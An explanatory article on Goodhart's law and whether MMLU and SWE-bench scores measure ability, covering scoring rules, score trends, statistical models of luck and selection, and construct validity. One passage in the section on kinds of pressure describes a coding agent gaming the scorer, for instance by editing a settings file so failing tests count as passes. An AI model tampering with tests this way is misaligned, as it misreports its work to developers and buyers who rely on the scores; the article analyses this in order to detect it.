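# Goodhart's law and whether benchmark scores measure capability: MMLU and SWE-bench

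## What MMLU and SWE-bench ask, and how they are scored

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Every model faces the same items under the same rule, so each result can be given as one number and compared with others. Two benchmarks have strongly influenced how people judge language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional knowledge. SWE-bench is a collection of repair tasks on real software.

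When developers compete on a benchmark, their scores can rise more than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This matters because several groups act on the scores.

Developers include scores on these benchmarks in launch announcements. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5 With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* reported in its opening lines that the model scored 80.9% on a version of SWE-bench, and compared this with 77.9% for an OpenAI model and 76.2% for a Google model. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* described the same test as the long-time gold standard for AI coding, on which American and Chinese developers competed for small leads.

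Buyers read the same tables. A firm that wants a model for contract review, for example, can seldom test every candidate on its own work, so it uses a public score instead. Paquin and Jain (2026) note in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* that practitioners widely read the single MMLU percentage as a measure of general capability.

Safety teams also use the scores to assess risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking catastrophic risks from its own models, has a category for how far a model can act without human help. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists SWE-bench among several tests for the "Medium" risk level in that category. A score that is too low can be as harmful here as one that is too high, because the team may miss a skill that calls for precautions.

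### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), when other tests were quickly becoming too easy for the top models. Those models passed the human level on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within about a year, and much the same happened with its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The researchers wanted questions that people must study to answer. They also wanted to test what a model had learned from general internet text, so MMLU has no large training set of its own.

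MMLU covers 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, professional law, medicine, nutrition and security studies. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Many are practice questions for exams like the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Others come from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some questions are set aside as worked examples or for tuning, and the rest make up the test. The 2020 paper counts 14,079 test questions, while the complete test set that Paquin and Jain analysed has 14,042. Every subject has at least 100 test questions. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%.

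One high school mathematics item uses invented units. Four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the task is to find how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. Forty-two baps make 70 yaps, and 70 yaps make 40 daps, so the correct answer is C.

The 2020 MMLU set-up scores only the model's choice of letter, not its working. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the main model in the paper, the testing program sent a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, up to five solved examples, the new question with its options, and the word "Answer:". The model assigned a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and the program took the most probable letter as the answer. The size of that probability doesn't affect the score. If C is correct and is the most probable letter, it counts the same at 0.31 as at 0.99, and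 a wrong answer scores zero at any level of confidence. For example, GPT-3 scored zero on a question about the number of chromosomes in human body cells because it chose 23, with 97.5% confidence, when the answer is 46 (23 is the number of pairs).

The harness is the software around a model during a test: the prompts, tools, limits and scoring code. It affects the score even on a test as simple as MMLU. On the same questions, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% with solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% without them.

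The overall score is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. Guessing lifts it, most of all at the low end. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest, then

expected score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

For GPT-3's first score of 43.9%, *k* is about 25%, and for a score of 90% it is about 87%. This correction is rough because models rarely guess evenly, but it shows that GPT-3 could have earned its score while knowing only about a quarter of the answers.

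Each question counts once, so subjects with more questions weigh more in the overall score. Paquin and Jain count 3,153 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 10,889 in other subjects. A model that answered every question in the other subjects correctly could miss more than four in ten of the technical questions and still score 90% overall. That is an extreme case, but models' scores do vary by subject. GPT-3 got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, which is close to guessing.

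Hendrycks and colleagues reported two human accuracy figures for MMLU. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, had no special training in the subjects and scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated the expert figure, 89.8%, without giving experts the test. They used the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile on the exams behind the questions (around 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess where they had no such figure. "Expert level" on MMLU therefore means something like the combined performance of strong candidates in 57 fields, some of it guessed, and one person probably couldn't reach it.

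### SWE-bench

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, but software engineering is harder to mark because the same bug may have many good fixes. SWE-bench therefore reuses the automated tests that programmers write for their own projects. These are short programs that run the code and check the results.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its material from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code and its history in repositories. Users report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue. A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, which the maintainers may merge into the code. A merged pull request therefore preserves a description of the problem, the code before the fix, the fix itself and often some new tests.

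The team collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and discarded cases where the software would not install or run properly or where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 items, including 850 from Django and 11 from Flask, both frameworks for building websites.

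For each item, the model receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and a snapshot of the code from just before the fix. The average snapshot has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The issue text includes only comments posted before work on the fix began, to keep out hints. The model produces a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The gold patch is the change the human programmer originally made, and it averages 33 lines across one or two files. The model sees neither the gold patch nor the tests used for scoring. The scoring program does not compare the two patches, so a patch that looks quite different from the gold patch still counts if it passes the tests.

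OpenAI chose a short item from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a good SWE-bench item. In the issue, a user reports that `kernS`, a function that turns text into a formula, crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. According to the error message, the code uses a variable named `kern` before giving it a value. After the model submits a patch, the harness restores the old code, applies the patch, adds the tests from the original pull request and runs them, and two kinds of test result count towards the score.

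- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. For this item, the human programmer had added a line to a test of `kernS`, requiring that the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` produce the formula 2*x*/(*x* − 1). On the old code that line triggers the crash. If the test passes after the model's patch, the patch has dealt with the reported problem.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** passed before the human fix and still pass after it, so they must also pass after the model's patch. They guard against side effects. Suppose a patch stopped the crash by changing how SymPy reads brackets everywhere. The new check on `kernS` would pass, older tests on other formulas would start to fail, and the item would count as unsolved.

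The median item has 51 pass-to-pass tests. They come from the test files that the original pull request edited, so damage elsewhere in the library could go unnoticed.

SWE-bench gives no partial credit. An item counts as resolved if the patch applies to the code and every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds, and the score is the percentage of items resolved. Jimenez and colleagues describe a near miss on Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. In the issue, a section came out in the wrong format when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the team had trained for this kind of work, edited the right function, but its new code behaved as though the setting were always on. It failed a hidden test that builds the documentation with the setting off, so the item counted as unresolved.

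Luck helps far less on SWE-bench than on MMLU, because there is no short list of answers to pick from. The best model in the first round of results, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the items, or about 45 of them. Some of its failures had little to do with understanding the bug, since more than half of its patches were too badly formatted to apply to the code. The harness was also crude. The codebases were far too long for the models of 2023 to read whole, so a keyword search chose which files to show. In one setting, for almost half of the items, the search found none of the files that the gold patch edits. Given exactly those files, Claude 2 resolved 4.8%. Later harnesses let a model work as an agent, which can open files, run commands and try out a change before it submits a patch.

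### SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a 500-item subset that professional developers had screened to remove unclear issues and unfair tests. The task format and scoring rule stayed the same. Most SWE-bench scores in later launch announcements come from this version, though it is often called just "SWE-bench".

Scores on SWE-bench Verified and the full SWE-bench can't be compared directly. The same OpenAI model, GPT-4o, resolved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified with the same agent software.

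The developers who screened the items also estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer, assuming the engineer could find the solution. They put 196 of the 500 items at under 15 minutes and 45 at more than an hour. OpenAI gave no human score to compare with MMLU's 89.8%, but it expected that a typical software engineer would resolve fewer than all of the items.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

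The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from about a third of the items to nearly all of them in less than two years. By August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score at 74.5%, two points above the model's previous version (Buntz, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.1 boosts AI coding and research with 64K context*). The next month, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% in ordinary runs and 82.0% with extra computing (Buntz, 2025, *‘Best coding model’ or just better?*). For the higher figure, Anthropic had the model make several attempts at each item, discarded patches that broke the visible tests and used another model to choose the best of the rest. The table shows the 77.2% figure.

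The highest score in the table is 95%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Digital Applied (2026) listed that score in a breakdown of Anthropic's own report on the model, alongside 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tech Jack Solutions attributed the same 95% to vals.ai, an independent leaderboard.

| Date | Benchmark | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
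| September 2020 | MMLU | GPT-3, largest version | 43.9% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| September 2020 | MMLU | UnifiedQA | 48.9% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| October 2023 | SWE-bench, full set | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench, full set | Best agent on the leaderboard | 20% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | Buntz |
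| September 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | Buntz |
| November 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | NDTV Profit |
| June 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95% | Digital Applied |

The MMLU rows show only where scores on that test started. UnifiedQA, the higher-scoring of the two models, was much smaller than GPT-3 but had extra training on other question-answering datasets. A score of 90% would match the 2020 estimate for experts.

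The SWE-bench rows do not all use the same harness, so part of the rise in scores comes from better software around the models. Even two scores for the same model can differ widely. Buntz's August article lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 53.6%, and the September one lists it at 67.2%. A change in the test set-up or an update to the model could explain the difference.

Some developers have stopped publishing these scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company stopped reporting Verified scores, citing faulty tests and the leak of solutions into training data, and recommended SWE-bench Pro to other developers. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes this successor as having harder items and the same two conditions for a pass. Top models at first resolved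 around 23% of its public items, while scoring above 70% on Verified.

Anthropic kept Verified a little longer, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, dated June, still has a section on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, however, began its account of the results with SWE-bench Pro. By September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 had dropped Verified and gave 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro. Both cards list GMMLU, a multilingual relative of MMLU, but neither has a section on MMLU itself. When Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compared it with rivals on newer benchmarks and mentioned neither MMLU nor SWE-bench Verified. Google did publish a Verified score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. MMLU results also remain available for many downloadable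 models. Paquin and Jain analysed the answers of 1,000 of them, from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

A buyer or a safety reviewer may still see scores from either benchmark in an old announcement or on a current leaderboard. "90% on MMLU" means that a model chose the right letter on about 12,640 of 14,042 questions. "80% on SWE-bench Verified" means that 400 of the model's 500 patches passed all their tests. What can we infer from these scores about how much medicine or law the model knows, or how well it would repair software that isn't in a benchmark?

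## How pressure on a score separates it from ability

People infer ability from scores because the models that scored higher were usually better at the work. Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy, is that such patterns tend to break down once people act on them.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to hold down inflation but could not set it directly, so many of them adopted targets for the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure money, and each country tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and other upheavals explained part of the trouble, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that countries had chosen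 as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written about Goodhart's law the year before. Her example was the 2.1, an upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes between them.

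*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) notes that Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, identified the problem before Goodhart and independently of him. In 1976 Campbell wrote that achievement tests may be good indicators of what pupils know as long as teachers aim at general competence. But "when test scores become the goal of the teaching process", the scores lose that value and the teaching suffers. Campbell's evidence included an experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors taught struggling pupils and earned money for each pupil's gain on a test. An evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied, correctly, that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell wrote that most people considered this a scandal but still disagreed about coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests. AI developers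 now face the same two issues when models are trained on a benchmark's own answers or on questions similar to those in the benchmark.

These three claims differ. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities. The banks could still count the money correctly, but the count no longer predicted income. Similarly, a score of 400 out of 500 patches passed can still be accurate after it has stopped predicting how well the model repairs other software. Strathern's version is about the measure itself and is more absolute because it drops "tend to". Campbell's is about people and is a matter of degree, since the pressure to corrupt a number grows as decisions depend on it more. Only Campbell's includes damage to the activity being measured. For a language model, that would mean using training time on what the benchmark rewards instead of what users need.

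### Ability plus discrepancy

None of these wordings gives a way to calculate anything. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a very simple equation:

*M* = *G* + discrepancy.

*M* is the measure people optimise, here the benchmark score, and *G* is the goal, here the ability. The discrepancy between them is everything else that affects the score, such as lucky guesses, a well-chosen prompt, leaked answers or faulty items.

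Suppose that ability and discrepancy both follow normal distributions (bell curves) and that they are independent, so that a model's ability gives no clue to its discrepancy. Put average ability at 0 and measure everything in standard deviations of ability. Let *e*² be the variance of the discrepancy divided by the variance of ability. Among all models that score *m*, the average ability is then

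expected *G* = *m*/(1 + *e*²).

This follows because the variance of the scores is 1 + *e*², of which ability contributes only 1. So on average, ability accounts for 1/(1 + *e*²) of a model's distance from the mean score.

If *e* = 0.5, a model that scores 2.5 has an expected ability of 2.5/1.25 = 2.0. If *e* = 1, so that discrepancy varies as much as ability does, its expected ability is 2.5/2 = 1.25, and half of its apparent lead isn't ability. This happens even when nobody cheats, because a very high score is more likely to include a helpful discrepancy than a harmful one.

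Small leads are even weaker evidence of greater ability. A model that scores 2.5 has about a 60% chance of being more able than one that scores 2.3 when *e* = 0.5, and about a 54% chance when *e* = 1.

Models with the top scores are the hardest to compare. With *e* = 0.5, the correlation between score and ability is 0.89 across all models but only about 0.53 within the top 1% of scores. With *e* = 1, it drops from 0.71 to about 0.30. The correlation drops because the top scores are close together, while models with the same score still differ in ability as much as they do at any other score. A benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better.

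### Thin tails and thick tails

In the bell-curve case, a higher score always means higher expected ability, however extreme the selection. The correlation between score and ability does weaken among the top scorers, but very slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect weak when pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it becomes harmful. Which effect occurs depends largely on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur.

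If the discrepancies between score and ability follow a bell curve, huge ones almost never happen, so an extreme score usually requires high ability as well as luck. Under a power law, which has thicker tails, huge discrepancies are rare but not negligible, and one of them can be the most likely explanation for an extreme score, regardless of ability.

A small example shows how the correlation between score and ability can turn negative. Suppose ability lies between 0 and 1, the density of the discrepancy falls with the fourth power of its size, and only candidates that score at least 3 are selected. A candidate with ability 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 2, and a candidate with ability 0 needs at least 3. Under this power law, a discrepancy that must exceed some value exceeds it by half that value on average. Selected candidates with ability 1 therefore have an average score of 1 + 3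 = 4, while those with ability 0 average 0 + 4.5 = 4.5. Among the selected candidates, the weaker ones tend to score higher. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted a similar case, the average ability of the selected candidates first rose as the threshold went up, then fell sharply, and ended where it would have been with no selection.

An exponentially distributed discrepancy falls between these cases. If ability is again limited to a fixed range, average ability rises to a plateau, and selecting for even higher scores neither raises nor lowers it. But if ability has a much thicker tail than the discrepancy, the highest scores are excellent evidence of high ability.

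A percentage score can't exceed 100, so no benchmark has a true power-law tail, but the same thing can happen on a small scale. For example, 99 models might score between 60% and 88% on MMLU without memorising the answers, while a weak model that memorised them scores 95%. A buyer who tries the top ten models will find nine good ones, but one who takes only the top model will get the weak one.

### Does the discrepancy depend on ability?

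Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results assume that the discrepancy between score and ability doesn't depend on ability. Guessing breaks this assumption on MMLU. A model that knows 25% of the answers and guesses the rest at random gains about 19 points from guessing, while a model that knows 87% gains about 3. Faulty tests on SWE-bench also lower the scores of abler models more, because only a model that writes a correct patch can lose credit for one. Money may have the opposite effect, because a rich developer can pay for both better training and more tuning to the test, so that ability and discrepancy rise together.

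Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If *c* is the covariance between ability and discrepancy, in the same units as before, the bell-curve formula for high scores becomes

expected *G* = *m*(1 + *c*)/(1 + *e*² + 2*c*).

The model that scores 2.5 with *e* = 0.5 has an expected ability of 2.0 under independence. It drops to about 1.8 if *c* = 0.25 and rises to 2.5 if *c* = −0.25. In that last case, a reader who lowered the score to allow for luck would underrate the model.

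For bell curves, expected ability generally keeps rising while the correlation at the top fades, even when ability and discrepancy are linked. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign Goodhart effect. They reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its lowest possible value. This happens in their thick-tailed example, where large discrepancies go mostly to candidates with little ability. The goal falls faster when the tail is thinner, so tail thickness alone can't be relied on as a guide once ability and discrepancy are linked.

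Even a high overall correlation offers limited protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used what they call a toy model to simulate choosing a program that recommends content to a user. Their test underestimated how far the user's tastes would drift towards what the program had already shown. Across 100,000 candidate programs, test results had a correlation of 0.8 with true performance. Most buyers would be impressed by a benchmark that correlated this well with real work. Yet the program with the best test result scored 61,099 on the test and only 986 in true performance, while the best program available would have reached a true performance of 56,539.

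### Four ways for the link to break

The equation treats the discrepancy as a single quantity. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart effects by how they arise. It builds on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates each type with an example from basketball.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect shown in the bell-curve calculation above, where selecting for a high score also selects for a discrepancy that raises the score. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in a room is probably not the best player. Likewise, the top model among the 1,000 whose MMLU answers Paquin and Jain analysed probably had some luck as well as knowledge. Every imperfect measure has this effect, but it is the mildest of the four. The top scorer is still the best bet, and a reader who knows *e* can correct the estimate.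 Demski and Garrabrant make the same point in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limit. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that improves from 30% to 60% is mostly fixing ordinary bugs that it couldn't fix before. Near 100%, few ordinary bugs remain, and some of the remaining tasks have tests that reject correct patches. A model can pass those only if its patch happens to meet an unstated requirement or it has already been exposed to the solution, so the last few points may measure something other than repair skill. Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal effects harder to foresee than regressional ones because the change is abrupt.

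*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, such as playing basketball in order to grow taller. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of four-option questions until it never mishandles the format. Its scores on MMLU and other multiple-choice tests rise, but if the training taught only the format, the model has no more knowledge of law or medicine than before. Garrabrant points out that this problem disappears when people only choose among existing models, since choosing a model doesn't change it.

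*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a software firm might use SWE-bench to choose a model to repair its code. The model's developer wants the contract, knows the firm will look at this score, and can train the model heavily on the 12 Python projects in the benchmark. Garrabrant regards adversarial Goodhart as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. In his recollection, Goodhart also describes authorities who set a target and then change their own behaviour so that they can report success.

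*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional effects don't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful. The first objection is historically right, because ordinary statistical luck would not have affected the banks' chosen targets more than other measures, but readers of scores still have to allow for luck. The second objection matters more in practice, because "adversarial" could cover a developer who practises on similar tasks, a developer who trains on the test itself and a model that tampers with the scoring program, and no single check would catch all three.

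### Four kinds of pressure, and the checks that reveal them

For someone who has to judge a score, it is more useful to ask what the developer or the model actually did.

The developer may have picked the best of many models. Suppose it trains 20 versions, each with an 80% chance of resolving any item in SWE-bench Verified, and treat the 500 items as independent. The scores will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the best of the 20 scores will average about 83%, with the extra three points due to luck. If the versions differ in ability, picking the best also finds a better model, but its score will still be somewhat too high.

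Another kind of pressure is benchmaxxing, in which a developer tunes a model towards a particular benchmark, including its format, without training on its test items. On SWE-bench, a developer might have the model practise on thousands of other GitHub issues inside the same harness. Some of the gain is real, because a model that no longer submits badly formatted patches, as Claude 2 often did, is more useful to everyone. Other gains, such as a habit that suits only the 12 projects in the benchmark, don't help elsewhere.

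A model trained on the test items can reproduce an answer without being able to work it out. The presence of benchmark items or close copies in the training data is called contamination, and it can be unintentional. Both benchmarks use material from public web pages, so a developer that collects text from the internet may pick up their items.

Finally, the model itself may game the scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when developers train a model against an imperfect automatic judge. It did not examine this possibility because its models were too weak for such strategies, but it predicted that later systems would be capable of them. The opportunity depends heavily on the benchmark. A model that only picks a letter on MMLU has nothing to tamper with, but an agent on SWE-bench writes code that runs alongside the tests, so it could, for instance,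 change a settings file to make failing tests count as passes.

| Check | Best of many | Tuning to the format | Training on test items | Gaming the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items, same format and scorer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same items, new format | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Search of the training data | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reading the model's working and its patches | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
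| Results in real work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New items help detect scores inflated by luck or memory, because neither carries over to questions that the developer hasn't used and the model hasn't seen. More generally, Garrabrant recommends optimising one measure, then estimating the true value with a second whose errors are independent of the first's. But new items don't correct errors they share with the old ones. A model that has mastered the old format will also do well on new items in that format, and a model that can tamper with the old tests can probably tamper with the new ones.

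Changing the question format only partly solves the problem of memorised answers. Reordering the options will lower the score of a model that has learned "the answer is C", but may not affect one that has learned the text of the right option. Searching the training data is more direct, but usually only the developer can do it.

Results in real work can reveal all four kinds of pressure, but they are slow to collect and don't show which kind was responsible. Using several benchmarks is quicker, and gaming all of them is harder than gaming one. Averaging their scores reduces ordinary noise, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that the average has as thick a tail as the worst of its parts, so one badly leaked benchmark can still distort it.

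### When a score will fail, and by how much

Goodhart's law is too weak a claim to show that SWE-bench scores are worthless just because developers compete on them. By Goodhart's own account, it was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and Goodhart wrote only that a regularity will "tend to" collapse. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes a stronger version from Goodhart's 1984 work, in which the regularity simply collapses, but neither version specifies when the collapse happens or how large it is.

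Calculating when selection on a score starts to do harm requires knowing how ability is distributed. In two of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's thick-tailed examples, the discrepancy between score and ability is equally small compared with ability (*e* = 1/256) and has an equally thick tail. When ability is spread evenly over a fixed range, selection starts to do harm at around the top 1 in 256 candidates. When ability follows a power law, harm starts only at about the top 1 in 4 million. A developer choosing among a few hundred models could therefore be in trouble in the first case but safe in the second.

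Telling which situation applies requires knowing the distribution of the discrepancy, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave estimating its tail from a sample as an open problem. Large discrepancies are rare, so a modest sample may contain none. The models people study closely are often those that already scored well, which biases the sample. It is also hard to tell whether the discrepancy is independent of ability, because nobody can observe ability directly.

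Pressure on a benchmark is therefore a reason to look for a gap between score and ability, but a poor guide to its size. Scores may differ greatly from ability even when the models are ranked in nearly the right order, since rankings have held up well on some heavily reused tests. The only way to find the size of the gap for MMLU and SWE-bench is to measure it, which first requires specifying exactly which ability *G* stands for.

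## Stating what the score is supposed to show

The ability that *G* stands for is a construct, the psychologists' term for something people want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else. For MMLU the construct might be knowledge of 57 subjects, and for SWE-bench it might be skill at repairing software. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same MMLU score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so the first step in checking a score is to write down the claim it is meant to support.

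### One score, several claims

If a model scores 90% on MMLU, the narrowest claim is that it answered 90% of the questions correctly in a particular harness. This claim only describes the test result, and it needs little support beyond a correct answer key.

The claim that the model knows these subjects also covers questions it was not asked. This claim needs evidence that the test questions are a fair sample of each subject, that the model could answer them without being given four options, and that it had not seen the answers in training.

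The claim that a model is "generally capable" covers tasks that look nothing like an exam, such as planning a project or noticing that a request makes no sense. Getting more exam questions right can't support that claim. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim about a broad construct requires an account of how the construct relates to other abilities and to things people can measure, and that AI research doesn't yet have one.

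SWE-bench scores are easy to overstate in the same way. The claim "The model's patches passed the tests on 400 of these 500 items" requires only a working test harness. "The model can fix reported bugs in Python projects" also requires evidence that the 12 projects resemble other projects, that the hidden tests catch wrong patches, and that the model was not repeating fixes it had seen. "The model can do a software engineer's job" requires evidence about all the work that the benchmark doesn't include.

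Developers often describe benchmark results in broader terms than the tasks tested. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, cites Anthropic's statement that Claude shows "graduate-level reasoning capabilities", which was based on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Anthropic also presented SWE-bench as its measure of "agentic coding", a much broader term than bug repair.

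*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats a claim based on benchmark scores as a conclusion that follows from the scores plus a list of assumptions. The person making the claim lists the assumptions, looks for evidence for and against each, and then narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. The main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what a picture shows. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures, models did 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the claim that ImageNet error rates hold for image recognition in general, but keep the claim that models which rank higher on ImageNet tend to recognise images better.

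### Kinds of validity

The weakest kind of evidence for a claim about a construct is *face validity*, which means that the test appears to measure the construct. SWE-bench has high face validity because its items are bugs that real users reported. But a test can appear to measure a construct and still give points for something else.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a test's items represent all the important parts of the construct. MMLU has questions from medical exams, but every item is a short text with four options, so none of them tests whether a model would ask a patient the right follow-up question. This gap is harmless if the claim is about medical exam knowledge, but serious if it is about medical practice.

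A test has *convergent validity* if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same construct. Models that do well on MMLU's law questions should also do well when they write out answers to similar questions.

*Discriminant validity* is the opposite requirement, that scores should not track a different construct too closely. If MMLU scores tracked skill at handling the answer format more closely than they tracked results on other knowledge tests, it would be hard to call MMLU a test of knowledge. Discriminant validity is difficult to show for language models because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for instance, found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

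*Criterion validity* is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. For SWE-bench, an obvious outcome is whether a project would accept the code. Maintainers judged this in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

Researchers disagree about whether all of these are parts of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues keep them separate because a buyer can use a score that reliably predicts the outcome they care about, even if nobody can say exactly which ability it reflects. Without that evidence, the buyer has to argue that the score measures a particular ability and that this ability matters for the outcome, which is harder.

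### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Many benchmark designers leave much of this work undone. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found 2,189 that contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini screened out papers that didn't fit, such as those about speed or energy use, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445.

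The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, covering the ability the designers wanted to measure and their choice of tasks, scoring and conclusions. For 46 of the papers, two reviewers answered the questions separately. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Designers took all their items from easily available data in 12.3% of cases, and some of their items in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity.

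Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers. Designers should define the ability precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately. They should keep unrelated skills out of the score, for example by checking whether a strict answer format lowers models' scores. The items should represent the whole range of the task, and designers who reuse old data should explain its limits. They should also test for contamination, report uncertainty when they compare models, and study wrong answers to see whether models failed because they lacked the ability being tested. Finally, they should argue openly for the benchmark's validity instead of assuming it.

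Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, as their worked example. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. But its designers also called it useful for probing "informal reasoning", and Bean and colleagues want more clarity about how performance on the problems relates to that broader ability. Solving a problem also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model could fail because of a multiplication error.

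By these standards, both MMLU and SWE-bench have weaknesses in their sampling. MMLU's mix of questions partly reflects what was freely available online. The SWE-bench team applied fixed rules, but only to a handful of popular projects. SWE-bench is more realistic than most of the benchmarks in the review.

The review covers conference papers only, so it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

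### Does MMLU measure one ability or several?

Paquin and Jain argue that a model's total MMLU score mostly reflects how well it retrieves facts, but also reflects a separable ability to reason. If they are right, the single percentage is harder to interpret than it would be if the whole test measured one thing.

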